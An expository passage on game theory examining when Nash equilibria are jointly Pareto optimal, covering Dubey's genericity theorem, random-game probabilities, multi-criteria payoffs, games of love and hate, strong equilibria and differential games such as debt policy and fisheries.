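This test compares the equilibrium with a lottery that the players may not be willing to follow. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* considers a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends a strategy to each player, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. The only correlated equilibrium of this game is mutual defection, so the device doesn't help these players, even though the linear programme finds a profile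 that is better for both.

### What independent randomising changes

Players can reach fewer expected payoffs when they randomise independently than when they share a coin. In the game above, if both players mix independently, all four cells occur with positive probability, and the poor ones lower the average. If player 1 is to get 3, a shared coin can give player 2 a payoff of 2.5. With independent randomising, player 2 gets at most about 1.96, when player 1 plays row 1 with probability 0.45 and player 2 plays column 1 with probability 0.30.

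Gatti and Sandholm call the set of undominated payoff pairs the Pareto curve. In this game it has three pieces:

- It starts at (2, 4) and runs straight towards (3, 1.3), while player 2 stays in column 1 and player 1 mixes.
- From about (2.26, 3.29) to (3.41, 1.52), both players mix and the curve bends.
- It then runs straight to (4, 1), with player 2 in column 2 and player 1 still mixing.

Except at its two ends, the curve lies below the straight line from (2, 4) to (4, 1), which the players could reach by randomizing with a shared coin. All four cells are undominated among the pure profiles, but only the two at the ends of the curve remain undominated when the players can mix independently.

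The Pareto curve can also have gaps. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two places. They get (2, 1) at the first place, (1, 2) at the second and (0, 0) if they miss each other. If they randomise independently, the only undominated outcomes are the two meetings, so the curve consists of two separate points. Choosing the place with a shared coin toss would give each friend 1.5 on average. Gatti and Sandholm find that the Pareto curve of a game with two strategies per player takes one of 19 forms and has at most four pieces, each a single point, a straight line or a curve with a quadratic formula.

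When players randomise independently, passing the linear programme's test is sufficient but not necessary for a profile to be a joint Pareto optimum. It is sufficient because independent mixing is a special case of a lottery over profiles. It is not necessary because, for example, the point at which player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.96 fails the test, but no pair of independent strategies improves on it.

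An exact test is still practical for two players with one payoff each. Gatti and Sandholm show that if any independent profile dominates a given one, then so does some profile in which each player mixes at most two pure strategies. With ten strategies each, there are 45 pairs of rows and 45 pairs of columns, so we only have to check 2,025 two-by-two games. They also show that with m strategies each, the whole Pareto curve has at most 24m⁸ pieces and can be computed in polynomial time.

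Two strategies are enough for each player when payoffs are pairs. If player 2's mixture is fixed, the payoff pairs player 1 can reach form a polygon. An undominated pair lies on an edge of the polygon, so player 1 can produce it by mixing the two strategies at that edge's corners. The same argument applies to player 2. If the full list has K payoffs, the polygon becomes a polytope in K dimensions, and each player may need up to K pure strategies. With two players and two criteria each, K is 4, so each player may need to mix four.

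### Why equilibria usually fail with one criterion each

When strategies are quantities such as prices or outputs, derivatives take over from tables. Take the two firms from the previous section again, but let production cost nothing. The price is still 12 minus their total output, so firm i's profit from an output of xᵢ is

u_i = x_i(12 − x₁ − x₂).

Firm i's best response to an output of x_j is (12 − x_j)/2, so in equilibrium each firm produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18.

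If firm 1 alone cuts its output slightly, from 4 to 4 − ε, its profit becomes (4 − ε)(4 + ε) = 16 − ε², while firm 2's becomes 4(4 + ε) = 16 + 4ε. Firm 1's loss is second-order in ε, so for small ε it is negligible next to firm 2's first-order gain. If both firms cut their output by ε, each earns 16 + 4ε − 2ε². This is more than 16 for any ε between 0 and 2 and is highest at ε = 1, where each firm produces 3.

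At an equilibrium in the interior of a player's strategy set, a small change in his own strategy has no first-order effect on his payoff, since otherwise he would change it. Small changes in the other players' strategies usually do have a first-order effect on his payoff, because they did not choose those strategies to maximize it. *Pareto Improvements of Nash Equilibria in Differential Games* (Seierstad, 2011) states that a two-player equilibrium is not Pareto optimal if both strategies are interior and each player's payoff has a non-zero derivative with respect to the other's strategy. If each player changes his strategy slightly in the direction that helps the other, both gain.

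Seierstad's condition is stricter for more than two players. Each player's move must either help all the others or hurt all of them.

The same reasoning works for games played over time. In one of Seierstad's examples, two players each own capital, which grows with production and shrinks with the owner's consumption. Each chooses a path of consumption and must end with a given amount of capital. If more capital for one player always raises the other's production, or always lowers it, then slight changes in both players' consumption over short periods can make them both better off than in an equilibrium where they fix their consumption paths in advance.

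### The derivative test in general

The general test uses a matrix of payoff derivatives, with one row for each criterion of each player and one column for each direction in which some player can move. An interior profile can be a joint optimum only if there are non-negative weights on the rows, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of every column zero. If no such weights exist, the players can move together in a direction that raises every payoff.

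Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, takes this condition from Stephen Smale and states it as an equivalence. Only the direction given here holds in general, but Dubey's proof uses only that direction. The converse can fail because the derivative is also zero at a minimum. It holds if the payoffs are concave and all the weights are positive, because the profile then maximises a weighted total of the payoffs.

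At the duopoly's equilibrium, the two rows are (0, −4) and (−4, 0). Their weighted sum is zero in both columns only if both weights are zero, so the equilibrium fails the test for joint Pareto optimality.

With three players an interior equilibrium can pass, but only by coincidence. Suppose each player i chooses a number xᵢ, and the payoffs are

- u₁ = x₃ − x₂ − x₁²
- u₂ = x₁ − x₃ − x₂²
- u₃ = x₂ − x₁ − x₃²

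Each player does best by choosing 0, so the equilibrium is for all three to choose 0. A change in one player's choice helps one of the others exactly as much as it harms the third, so these effects cancel when the payoffs are added. The sum is −(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²), which is highest when all three choose 0, so the equilibrium is a joint Pareto optimum.

If we replace x₂ with 1.1x₂ in the first payoff, everyone still plays 0 in equilibrium, but the balance no longer holds. All three players gain if they move to −0.0155, −0.015 and −0.016, but only by about 0.00025 each, so an equilibrium can fail the test by a negligible margin.

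### Dubey's theorem

Dubey proves that such coincidences are rare. His games have two or more players with one payoff each. Each player's strategy set is a simplex, such as a segment or a triangle, and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. Two games are close if their payoffs, along with the first and second derivatives, differ little everywhere. The theorem says that there is an open, dense set of games in which:

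- the number of Nash equilibria is finite;
- at any Nash equilibrium that is a joint Pareto optimum, at least one player is at a vertex of his strategy set;
- at any strong Nash equilibrium, at most one player is not at a vertex.

A set of games is dense if every game has games in the set arbitrarily close to it, and open if sufficiently small changes to any game in the set keep it in the set. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can reach a dominating list for its members while the other players keep their strategies fixed.

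The proof relies on counting equations. Suppose n players each choose one number. At an interior equilibrium, the derivative of each player's payoff with respect to their own choice is zero. This gives n equations in n unknowns, which typically have isolated solutions. For the equilibrium to be a joint Pareto optimum, the rows of the derivative matrix must also be linearly dependent. This adds another equation, and the resulting system of n + 1 equations in n unknowns typically has no solution.

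The exception for vertices is necessary because a player at a vertex may want to go further than his strategy set allows. His payoff then need not be flat there, and one of the equations no longer applies. Dubey illustrates this with a game in which player 1 chooses the horizontal coordinate of a point in the unit square and player 2 chooses the vertical one. Each player has an ideal point, which may lie outside the square, and his loss is the squared distance between it and the chosen point.

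If the ideal points are (0.2, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.4), the players choose (0.2, 0.4) in equilibrium. This is not a joint optimum, because (0.26, 0.58) is closer to both ideal points. If the ideal points are (1.5, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.7), player 1 chooses 1, the largest value he can, and player 2 chooses 0.7. The resulting point, (1, 0.7), is the closest one in the square to player 2's ideal, so any change would hurt player 2. The equilibrium is therefore a joint optimum, and it remains one if we shift the ideal points slightly.

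Dubey (1978) remarks in *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, an earlier version of the paper, that if the strategy sets have no vertices, as with spheres, typically no equilibrium is a joint optimum.

The theorem also covers finite games with mixed strategies, where the vertices are the pure strategies. An equilibrium in which every player mixes is therefore typically not a joint optimum, and in a typical strong equilibrium every player uses a pure strategy. The two friends have an equilibrium in which each goes to the place he prefers with probability 2/3. It gives each friend 2/3 on average, and both would do better in either pure equilibrium. Dubey's theorem allows exceptions. The best known are zero-sum games, in which every equilibrium is a joint optimum.

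### How often pure equilibria pass

Dubey's theorem does not determine how often an equilibrium at a vertex is a joint optimum. The only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is at a vertex, and it is not a joint optimum. One way to study the frequency is to draw games at random. Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, presents results on finite random games that J. E. Cohen published in 1998. There are n players, player p has m_p pure strategies, and every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Given that a pure profile is a Nash equilibrium, Cohen asks how likely it is that no other pure profile dominates it. Only the ranking of payoffs matters, so the answer does not depend on the distribution, and we can take payoffs to be uniform between 0 and 1.

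At an equilibrium, player p's payoff x_p is the best of m_p draws. A profile that differs in one player's strategy cannot dominate the equilibrium, because the player who moved gets less. That leaves

M = m₁m₂…mₙ − (m₁ + … + mₙ) + n − 1

profiles in which at least two players have moved. Each of them dominates with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), independently of the others. The equilibrium therefore passes with probability

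(1 − (1 − x₁)…(1 − xₙ))^M,

and we average this over the possible values of x₁, …, xₙ, where x_p has density m_p x_p^(m_p − 1).

For two players with m strategies each, the formula gives:

| Strategies per player | Chance that a pure equilibrium passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| very many | 0.60 |

Equilibria pass less often as the number of strategies grows, because more alternatives might dominate them. But Taylor reports that, for any fixed number of players, the probability of passing stays above 1/e, or about 0.37, however many strategies there are. For two players it approaches about 0.60. The best of m draws falls short of 1 by roughly E/m, where E is a random number with mean 1, so the limit is the average of e^(−E₁E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the two players' values of E.

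Adding players creates many more profiles that could dominate an equilibrium, but each has to satisfy more people to do so. With two strategies per player, the chance that an equilibrium is a joint Pareto optimum is 0.89 for two players, 0.88 for three and 0.895 for four, and it tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

In a large group, an equilibrium can easily pass the test for joint Pareto optimality, because one player who would lose from a switch is enough to stop the alternative from dominating it. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020) studies efficiency in a different sense, the average payoff. It shows that the average payoffs at the best profile, the best pure equilibrium and the worst pure equilibrium each converge to a constant as the number of players grows. In Cohen's simulations of two-player games, the chance that an equilibrium reaches the highest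 total payoff falls rapidly as strategies are added.

These figures depend on the payoffs being independent. If both players always receive the same payoff, a pure equilibrium is a cell that is best in its row and column, and it is a joint optimum only if it is the best in the whole table. Taylor gives the chance that it is a joint optimum as (2m − 1)/m², which is 0.36 for five strategies, half the figure for independent payoffs. So players with identical payoffs are more likely than players with independent payoffs to be stuck at an equilibrium that both would like to leave.

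A random game has one pure equilibrium on average, but it may have none. With two players and many strategies, the probability of having none is about 1/e. The test behind all of these numbers uses only pure alternatives, so some equilibria that pass would fail if the players could use mixed strategies, as the one with payoffs (3, 1.3) does.

### What several criteria change

The duopoly equilibrium becomes a joint Pareto optimum if each firm also wants to sell as many units as it can, so that its criteria are its profit and its output xᵢ. Producing 4 units each is still a Pareto equilibrium, because a firm that produces more earns less and a firm that produces less sells less. A joint improvement cannot reduce either firm's output, so it must change the outputs to 4 + d₁ and 4 + d₂ with d₁, d₂ ≥ 0. Firm 1's profit would then be 16 − 4d₂ − d₁² − d₁d₂, which is below 16 unless d₁ and d₂ are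 both zero. Moving to 3 units each still raises both profits, but it is no longer a joint improvement because each firm sells one unit less.

In the derivative matrix, the rows for profit are (0, −4) and (−4, 0) as before, and the rows for sales are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights of 1 on each profit and 4 on each sales figure, both columns sum to zero.

Dubey's count of equations does not carry over here for two reasons. First, at an equilibrium, only a weighted sum of a player's payoffs has to be flat in his own strategy. We are free to choose the weights, so the equilibria tend to form whole families instead of isolated points. Second, the matrix has four rows and two columns, so its rows are always linearly dependent. We still have to check whether the weights in that dependence can all be non-negative. This condition consists of inequalities, which usually still hold after a small change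 in the game.

Adding criteria doesn't always make a dominated equilibrium jointly Pareto optimal, since a change that improves the old criteria may improve the new ones too. For example, if each firm also wanted a higher price for the good, cutting output would improve that criterion as well. But any profile that dominates after a criterion is added must be at least as good on all the original criteria. The addition can therefore make a joint optimum dominated only if another profile ties with it on the original criteria and is better on the new one.

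### The joint optima of the factories

The factories' strategies can vary in two directions, p and q, and there are four criteria. The payoffs are linear, so we can find all the joint optima without derivatives. They also contain no product of p and q, so a shared coin gives the same average payoffs as two separate coins with the same probabilities. The joint optima are therefore the same whichever kind of randomising we allow.

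Suppose first that s is below 1. Then every profile is a joint optimum. The proof uses a weighted sum of the payoffs, with weight 1 + s on each factory's profit and 1 − s on its air quality. The terms in p are (1 + s)(1 − s) from the profits and −(1 − s)(1 + s) from the air quality, so they cancel, as do the terms in q. The sum is therefore 14 − 2s at every profile. Since all the weights are positive, a profile that dominated another would have a higher sum, so no profile dominates another.

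Now suppose s is 1 or more. If p and q are both positive, both factories can reduce their probability of running dirty by the same small amount ε. Each factory's profit then changes by (s − 1)ε, which is not negative, and its air quality improves by (s + 1)ε. The original profile is therefore not a joint optimum.

If p = 0, no such improvement exists. A's profit and air quality add up to 7 − 2sq, so raising q lowers at least one of them. B's add up to 7 − 2sp, so p must stay at 0 for the same reason. With p at 0, lowering q lowers B's profit. The same argument works if q = 0, so the joint optima are exactly the profiles in which at least one factory runs clean for certain. The prisoner's dilemma in *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* has the same structure, and its joint optima are the profiles in which at least one player cooperates for certain.

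The threshold is s = 1 because at that value the neighbour's smoke costs a factory as much profit as its own smoke brings in. Cleaning up together then leaves profits unchanged and improves the air. The weight on air quality is zero at s = 1, so the weighted-total argument no longer works.

When the smoke blows away, if both firms clean up by ε, each firm's profit rises by ε and its air quality by 2ε. If p = 0, then q cannot rise without worsening A's air, p cannot rise without worsening B's air, and q cannot fall without lowering B's profit. The joint optima are therefore the same as at s = 2.

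| Version | Pareto equilibria | Joint optima |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | every profile | p = 0 or q = 0 |
| s = 1/2 | every profile | every profile |
| Smoke blows away | only p = q = 1 | p = 0 or q = 0 |

The joint optima are a strict subset of the equilibria at s = 2. The two sets are equal at s = 1/2 and disjoint when the smoke blows away.

The equality at s = 1/2 depends largely on our not knowing how the factories trade profit for air. An interior profile is an equilibrium if the factories weight profit and air equally, but a joint optimum if they weight profit three times as heavily as air. Suppose we learn that both factories put weight w on profit and 1 − w on air. If w is below 1/2, both run clean, and no other profile is better for both. If w is at least 3/4, both run dirty, and again no other profile is better for both. But if w is between 1/2 and 3/4, both run dirty although each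 would prefer that both run clean. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which we could not see by comparing only the lists.

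## Games whose equilibria are joint Pareto optima

Dubey's theorem concerns typical games, but some games have a special structure that makes some or all of their equilibria joint Pareto optima. We can often recognise this structure without computing an equilibrium.

Most results of this kind assume one payoff number per player, but a simple argument, which I will call the weighting argument, often extends them to lists of payoffs. Suppose x is an equilibrium of a weighted game with positive weights, and no profile dominates x in the players' weighted totals. Then x is a joint Pareto optimum of the original game, because a profile that dominated x in the full list of payoffs would raise at least one player's weighted total and lower none. The converse fails because an equilibrium can be undominated in the full list but dominated in the weighted totals, as happens to the factories at s = 1/2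 when they put a weight between 1/2 and 3/4 on profit.

### Players who do not affect one another

If each player's payoffs depend only on his own strategy, the Pareto equilibria are exactly the joint Pareto optima, for any number of criteria.

- Suppose x is a Pareto equilibrium and y dominates it. Then some player i has a better list at y than at x. His list depends only on his own strategy, so he could have reached it by moving alone, which contradicts the equilibrium.
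- Suppose x is a joint optimum and some player could reach a dominating list by moving alone. Nobody else's payoffs would change, so the new profile would dominate x, which is a contradiction.

The factories are in this position at s = 0. Independent choices are not enough. At s = 2 the neighbour's smoke never changes a factory's best responses, but it lowers the factory's payoffs, and most of the equilibria are not joint Pareto optima.

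The result can also fail when players share a constraint. Suppose two climbers on one rope must climb equally far, and each cares only about his own height. Neither can move alone, so every common height is an equilibrium, but only the greatest is a joint optimum.

Pareto equilibria can be joint optima when only one player affects the other. Suppose the wind always blows from A to B, so that A's payoffs are (3 + p, 4 − p) and B's are (3 + q − sp, 4 − q − sp). Every profile is still a Pareto equilibrium and, however large s is, also a joint optimum. A dominating profile cannot lower either of A's payoffs, so it must leave p unchanged. With p fixed, any change in q lowers either B's profit or its air quality.

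The same reasoning works if we can order the players so that each one's payoffs depend only on his own strategy and those of earlier players, and if each player has only one strategy that gives him his equilibrium list of payoffs, given the earlier players' strategies. Without the second condition, a player might have two strategies that are equally good for him and choose the one that is worse for a later player.

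### Players who share a payoff

Suppose every player's payoff at a profile x is the same number P(x). Then the joint Pareto optima are exactly the profiles that maximise P. Each of them is an equilibrium, because no player can raise P by deviating alone. So if P has a maximum, at least one equilibrium is a joint optimum.

Other equilibria can be worse for every player. Suppose two players each choose L or R, and both receive 2 if they both choose L, 1 if they both choose R, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing R is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses L with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

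If each player chooses from a convex set and P is concave and differentiable, every equilibrium maximizes P. At an equilibrium x, P does not rise when any one player moves slightly towards his part of another profile y. The slope of P from x towards y is the sum of the slopes for these single-player moves, so it isn't positive either, and by concavity P(y) is no larger than P(x). The result can fail if P is not differentiable. For example, if P is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, it is concave, but any profile with x₁ = x₂ is an equilibrium, even if another profile gives a higher P.

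Suppose the players share the same list of several criteria. Every joint optimum is still a Pareto equilibrium, because a player who could improve the list alone would improve it for everyone. But concavity no longer rules out equilibria that are not joint optima. For example, suppose two councils are choosing the site of a shared depot. One sets its east–west coordinate x and the other its north–south coordinate y, and both want it close to a town at (0, 0) and a port at (1, 1). The two criteria are minus the squared distance to the town and minus the squared distance to the port. The joint optima are the points on the line segment between the town and the port.

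However, every point in the square is a Pareto equilibrium. At (0.2, 0.8), neither council acting alone can move the depot closer to one place without moving it further from the other. Yet (0.5, 0.5) is closer to both, with squared distances of 0.5 instead of 0.68. The first council is acting as if the town mattered more, and the second as if the port did. If they agreed on positive weights for the two places, they would again share a single concave payoff, and the equilibrium would be a joint optimum.

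### Players with strictly opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game with payoff lists, one player's gain in any criterion is the other's loss, so u₂(x) = −u₁(x) for every profile x. If a profile y dominated x, no entry of u₁ or −u₁ could be lower at y than at x. The two profiles would then have the same payoffs, which contradicts dominance. Every profile, including every equilibrium, is therefore a joint Pareto optimum.

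More generally, every profile is a joint optimum whenever some positively weighted sum of all the players' criteria is constant, by the same argument as for the factories at s = 1/2. This includes zero-sum games with any number of players.

The result gives little information about how good an equilibrium is, because every blunder also leads to a joint Pareto optimum. For example, if a chess player resigns on the first move, the outcome is a joint Pareto optimum, since any other result would be worse for his opponent.

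We can turn any game into a zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' payoffs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this device in 1944. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual C gives each original player 2 and mutual N gives each 1, the added player gets −4 at mutual C and −2 at mutual N. Mutual N is now a joint optimum because switching to mutual C would lower the added player's payoff, but the original players are no better off.

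In a two-player zero-sum game with single-number payoffs, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and a player's equilibrium strategy guarantees him at least his equilibrium payoff whatever his opponent does. When payoffs are lists of numbers, different equilibria can give different payoffs. For example, if one player chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other's choice has no effect, both options give Pareto equilibria.

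The players must also be opposed in every criterion. Suppose two armies each choose to fight or hold, and care about territory and their own losses. If only one fights, it takes a unit of territory from the other, and neither has losses. If both fight, neither gains territory and each suffers a unit of losses. The armies are strictly opposed over territory, but both want to avoid losses. When both fight, each gets (0, −1), and an army that stopped fighting would get (−1, 0), so this is a Pareto equilibrium. It is not a joint optimum, because both would get (0, 0) if both held.

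### Players who affect one another only through their payoffs

A parent might care how happy a child is without caring what the child does to become happy. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study games in which all influence between players takes this form. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, u₋ᵢ),

where u₋ᵢ is the list of the other players' payoffs. The influence can be positive (love), negative (hate) or a mixture, and may change sign as payoffs change.

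These equations are circular, since my payoff depends on yours and yours on mine, so they may have no solution or several. Ray and Vohra therefore assume that the system is *coherent*, which means that two conditions hold at every profile x:

- Exactly one list of payoffs u solves all the equations.
- There is a bound B(x) such that if the largest entry of u, ignoring signs, exceeds B(x), then the largest entry of f(x, u) is smaller than it. The feedback between players therefore cannot make payoffs grow without limit.

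The system must also be *subcoherent*, meaning that it stays coherent when we fix the payoffs of any group of players, and each fᵢ must be continuous in the other players' payoffs. Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium is a joint Pareto optimum.

A linear example with two players shows why. Let

u₁ = g₁(x₁) + a u₂ and u₂ = g₂(x₂) + b u₁,

where g₁ and g₂ are the direct payoffs from the players' own strategies. The solution is u₁ = (g₁ + a g₂)/(1 − ab) and u₂ = (g₂ + b g₁)/(1 − ab). If ab is below 1, each player does best by maximising his own direct payoff.

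Now suppose another profile dominates the equilibrium, and let D₁ and D₂ be the changes in the two payoffs. Neither is negative and at least one is positive. The direct payoffs cannot rise above their maxima, so D₁ ≤ aD₂ and D₂ ≤ bD₁. If D₁ is positive, then a, D₂ and b must also be positive. Combining the inequalities gives D₁ ≤ abD₁ < D₁, because ab < 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a positive D₂.

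In their general proof, Ray and Vohra first show that a player gains from changing his strategy exactly when he would gain if the others' payoffs stayed fixed. They then suppose that a profile y dominates an equilibrium. With two players, they fix the strategies in y and plot each player's payoff against the other's. The two curves cross at the payoffs of y, and continuity and the bound force them to cross again. The profile y would then have two possible payoff lists, contradicting coherence. For more players, they show that a counterexample with n players would yield one with fewer, and no counterexample exists with one player.

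*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves a similar result under a different condition, assuming that the functions fᵢ are differentiable. In the linear example, this condition is only that ab < 1, whereas Ray and Vohra require both a and b to lie between −1 and 1. A spiteful player with a = −5 and a friendly one with b = 3 therefore satisfy the first condition but not the second.

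For n players with linear influence, Heifetz and colleagues use the matrix M that turns changes in payoffs into changes in direct payoffs. They assume that every square block of M formed from the same-numbered rows and columns has a positive determinant. By a lemma of David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido, for every non-zero list D of payoff changes, some entry of D and the matching entry of MD are then both positive or both negative. If D is a Pareto improvement, none of its entries is negative, so some player's direct payoff must rise, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

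Heifetz and colleagues show that in smooth games of this kind, every player's payoff has zero derivative with respect to every player's strategy at an interior equilibrium. Unlike the firms in the duopoly, a player in these games can help others only by changing his own payoff, which has zero derivative at his best strategy. Dubey's theorem does not apply because a small change to a game's payoffs will typically destroy this pattern of zero derivatives.

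#### An example and a counterexample

Ray and Vohra give an example from the theory of industrialisation. Consumers divide their spending equally among goods, and a firm can pay a fixed cost to produce its good more cheaply. Its profits add to national income and so to the demand for other goods. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two goods, wages are 100, and a firm that industrialises has a margin of half its revenue. If national income is Y, the firm earns Y/4 minus the fixed cost.

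If the fixed cost is 20, a firm earns about 6.7 by industrialising alone, and each earns 10 if both do. If the fixed cost is 30, a firm loses about 6.7 alone, and each loses 10 if both do. The firms cannot be trapped in a situation where neither industrialises alone although both would gain by doing so together. A firm helps the other only by making a profit, and one that would lose money alone would reduce demand for the other.

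The prisoner's dilemma can also take this form. A player who cooperates receives 9 − 2u, where u is the other's payoff, and one who defects receives 6 − 2u. Solving the equations gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. When only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. This is a linear system with a = b = −2, so ab = 4 and the theorem does not apply. The feedback is so strong that a player's final payoff rises when his direct payoff falls. Ray and Vohra limit the feedback by changing the two functions at high payoffs, which makes the system coherent but introduces jumps in the functions.

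Ray and Vohra show that almost any game with continuous payoffs can be written in the form uᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, u₋ᵢ), provided that any change in the others' strategies that affects one player's payoff also affects somebody else's. If the game has an inefficient equilibrium, every way of writing it in this form violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem is therefore useful only where we have independent reasons to think that players care about each other's payoffs and not their actions. Ray and Vohra write that they do not believe that Nash equilibria are efficient most of the time, or that games of love and hate are widespread.

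Not every joint optimum in these games is an equilibrium. In one example, two players who hate each other each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1's payoff is 1 − 2(0.5 − x₁)² + (0.5 − x₂)², and player 2's is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.5, which gives each a payoff of 1. If player 2 chooses 0 instead, player 1 gets 1.25 and player 2 gets 0.5, which is also a joint optimum. If the influence is never negative, however, one list of payoffs is best for everybody, and every equilibrium gives those payoffs.

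Here too, a shared constraint can keep an equilibrium from being Pareto optimal. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who each own part of a single unit of a good and cannot trade it or give it away. Each person's payoff is the logarithm of his share plus a multiple of the other's payoff. If this multiple is 1/2 for both and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, both would prefer shares of 0.8 and 0.2, but neither can bring this about.

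#### Why the theorem fails for lists

Ray and Vohra's theorem covers games where each player has a single payoff, and the factories at s = 2 show that it does not extend to lists of payoffs. B's profit minus its air quality is always 2q − 1, so B's list determines q. We can therefore write A's list as a function of p and B's list, and B's list as a function of q and A's list. If we replace calculated probabilities below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1, these functions are bounded and continuous, and every profile has exactly one solution. All the theorem's conditions then hold, but "both dirty" is a Pareto equilibrium that "both clean" dominates.

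At an equilibrium, only a weighted sum of A's payoffs has to be stationary with respect to A's choice. B's payoffs depend on the gap between A's profit and A's air quality, which A's choice changes directly. The theorem still holds if each player influences the others only through the weighted sum of his own payoffs, using the positive weights that support the equilibrium. The weighted game is then a game of love and hate, and the weighting argument applies.

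### Equilibria that no group can leave

A strong equilibrium is one that no group of players can improve on by changing strategies together. Zhao extends this definition to several criteria by putting all the group members' criteria in one list. Every strong equilibrium is both a Pareto equilibrium and a joint Pareto optimum, because a group can be a single player or all the players.

With two players, the only groups are each player alone and both together, so a strong equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium that is also a joint optimum. In the factory game, every profile is a strong equilibrium at s = 1/2. At s = 2, the strong equilibria are the profiles in which at least one factory runs clean for certain. There are none when the smoke blows away, and none in the prisoner's dilemma.

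With three or more players, intermediate groups make the condition much harder to meet. Suppose three people divide a prize of 1 by majority vote. Each names a division, and if at least two name the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise nobody gets anything. If all three name the same division, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because no one can change the result alone. If that division also uses up the whole prize, the equilibrium is a joint optimum. But someone must have a positive share, so the other two have less than 1 between them and could agree on a division that gives both of them more. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, although it has many efficient Nash equilibria.

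Strong equilibria are more common when there are several criteria, because a group can deviate only if doing so harms none of its members in any criterion. The concept therefore becomes less informative. The same is true of Pareto equilibrium.

### Games played over time

In a differential game, the players act continuously and their actions change a state, such as a stock of fish or a government's debt, that affects their payoffs. Case described a class of games with Pareto optimal equilibria in *A class of games having Pareto optimal Nash equilibria* (1974). In *N-Player Stochastic Differential Games* (1974), Varaiya gave general conditions for Pareto optimality when the state also changes randomly.

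Varaiya's players observe the state and minimise expected costs. Each player's Hamiltonian measures the full cost of acting in a certain way now. It is his current cost plus the product of the direction in which the actions push the state and the effect of the state on his expected future costs. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if, at every time and state, each player's action minimises his Hamiltonian given the others' actions.

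The equilibrium is also efficient if the players' actions together minimise a weighted sum of the Hamiltonians, for some non-negative weights that are not all zero. This condition is also necessary if the costs and state movements that the players can produce at each moment form a convex set. Varaiya found it intriguing that the weights must be the same at every time and in every random state, since constant weights are sufficient but not necessary in games without randomness.

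He uses a weak definition of efficiency, under which an outcome is efficient if no alternative makes every player strictly better off. If all the weights are positive, the equilibrium is also a joint Pareto optimum in the usual sense. He gives a similar condition for what he calls the core, which is a weak form of strong equilibrium. In that condition, a player's weight can differ from group to group.

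#### A method for finding efficient equilibria

Varaiya's conditions are hard to check because they involve the players' future costs, which we usually do not know before solving the game. *Identification of Efficient Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* (Rincón-Zapatero, Martín-Herrán and Martínez, 2000) presents a method that avoids this problem for two players who maximise payoffs. Each player's action uᵢ is a single number that depends on the time and the state x. Let Lᵢ be player i's current payoff and f the rate at which the state changes.

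The method has three steps:

- Write the conditions for a Nash equilibrium as two differential equations for the strategies themselves.
- Impose a necessary condition for efficiency, that at least one player's Hamiltonian is flat in the *other* player's action. If neither were, both players could gain from small changes, as in Seierstad's argument for static games. For player 1, the condition is (∂L₁/∂u₂)(∂f/∂u₁) = (∂L₁/∂u₁)(∂f/∂u₂), which contains no future payoffs.
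- Use this condition to express one strategy in terms of the other. There are now two equations for a single unknown strategy, and a standard compatibility test from the theory of differential equations shows whether they can have a common solution.

If player 1's Hamiltonian is concave in both actions, the condition for player 1 is also sufficient. The equilibrium is then the plan player 1 would choose if he controlled both players, and it is efficient because it gives him the best possible outcome.

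Rincón-Zapatero and colleagues apply this to government debt. A fiscal authority controls the deficit, a central bank controls the revenue from creating money, and x is the amount by which debt exceeds its target. If u₁ and u₂ are the deviations of the deficit and the revenue from their own targets, debt changes at the rate rx + u₁ − u₂, where r is the interest rate. The fiscal authority wants to keep u₁² + ηu₂² + λx² small, and the bank wants to keep u₂² + κx² small. The condition for the fiscal authority is u₂ = −u₁/η.

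Linear strategies then give an efficient equilibrium only if both players discount the future at rate 2r and λ(1 + 2η) = κη(1 + η). For example, with η = 1, κ = 3 and λ = 2, for every unit of excess debt the fiscal authority cuts the deficit by one unit and the bank raises its revenue by one unit. This efficient equilibrium disappears if λ changes slightly.

#### Fisheries

Martín-Herrán and Rincón-Zapatero (2005), in *Efficient Markov perfect Nash equilibria*, extend the method to more players and several state variables, and apply it to countries that share fish stocks. Chiarella and colleagues had shown in 1984 that such games can have efficient equilibria if each country commits at the start to a schedule of catches. Martín-Herrán and Rincón-Zapatero instead let catches depend on the current stock, and require the strategies to form an equilibrium from any starting stock.

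If a country cares only about its own catch, and each catch reduces the stock one for one, the efficiency condition would hold only if the country fished until the marginal value of its catch was zero. The equilibrium is therefore not efficient.

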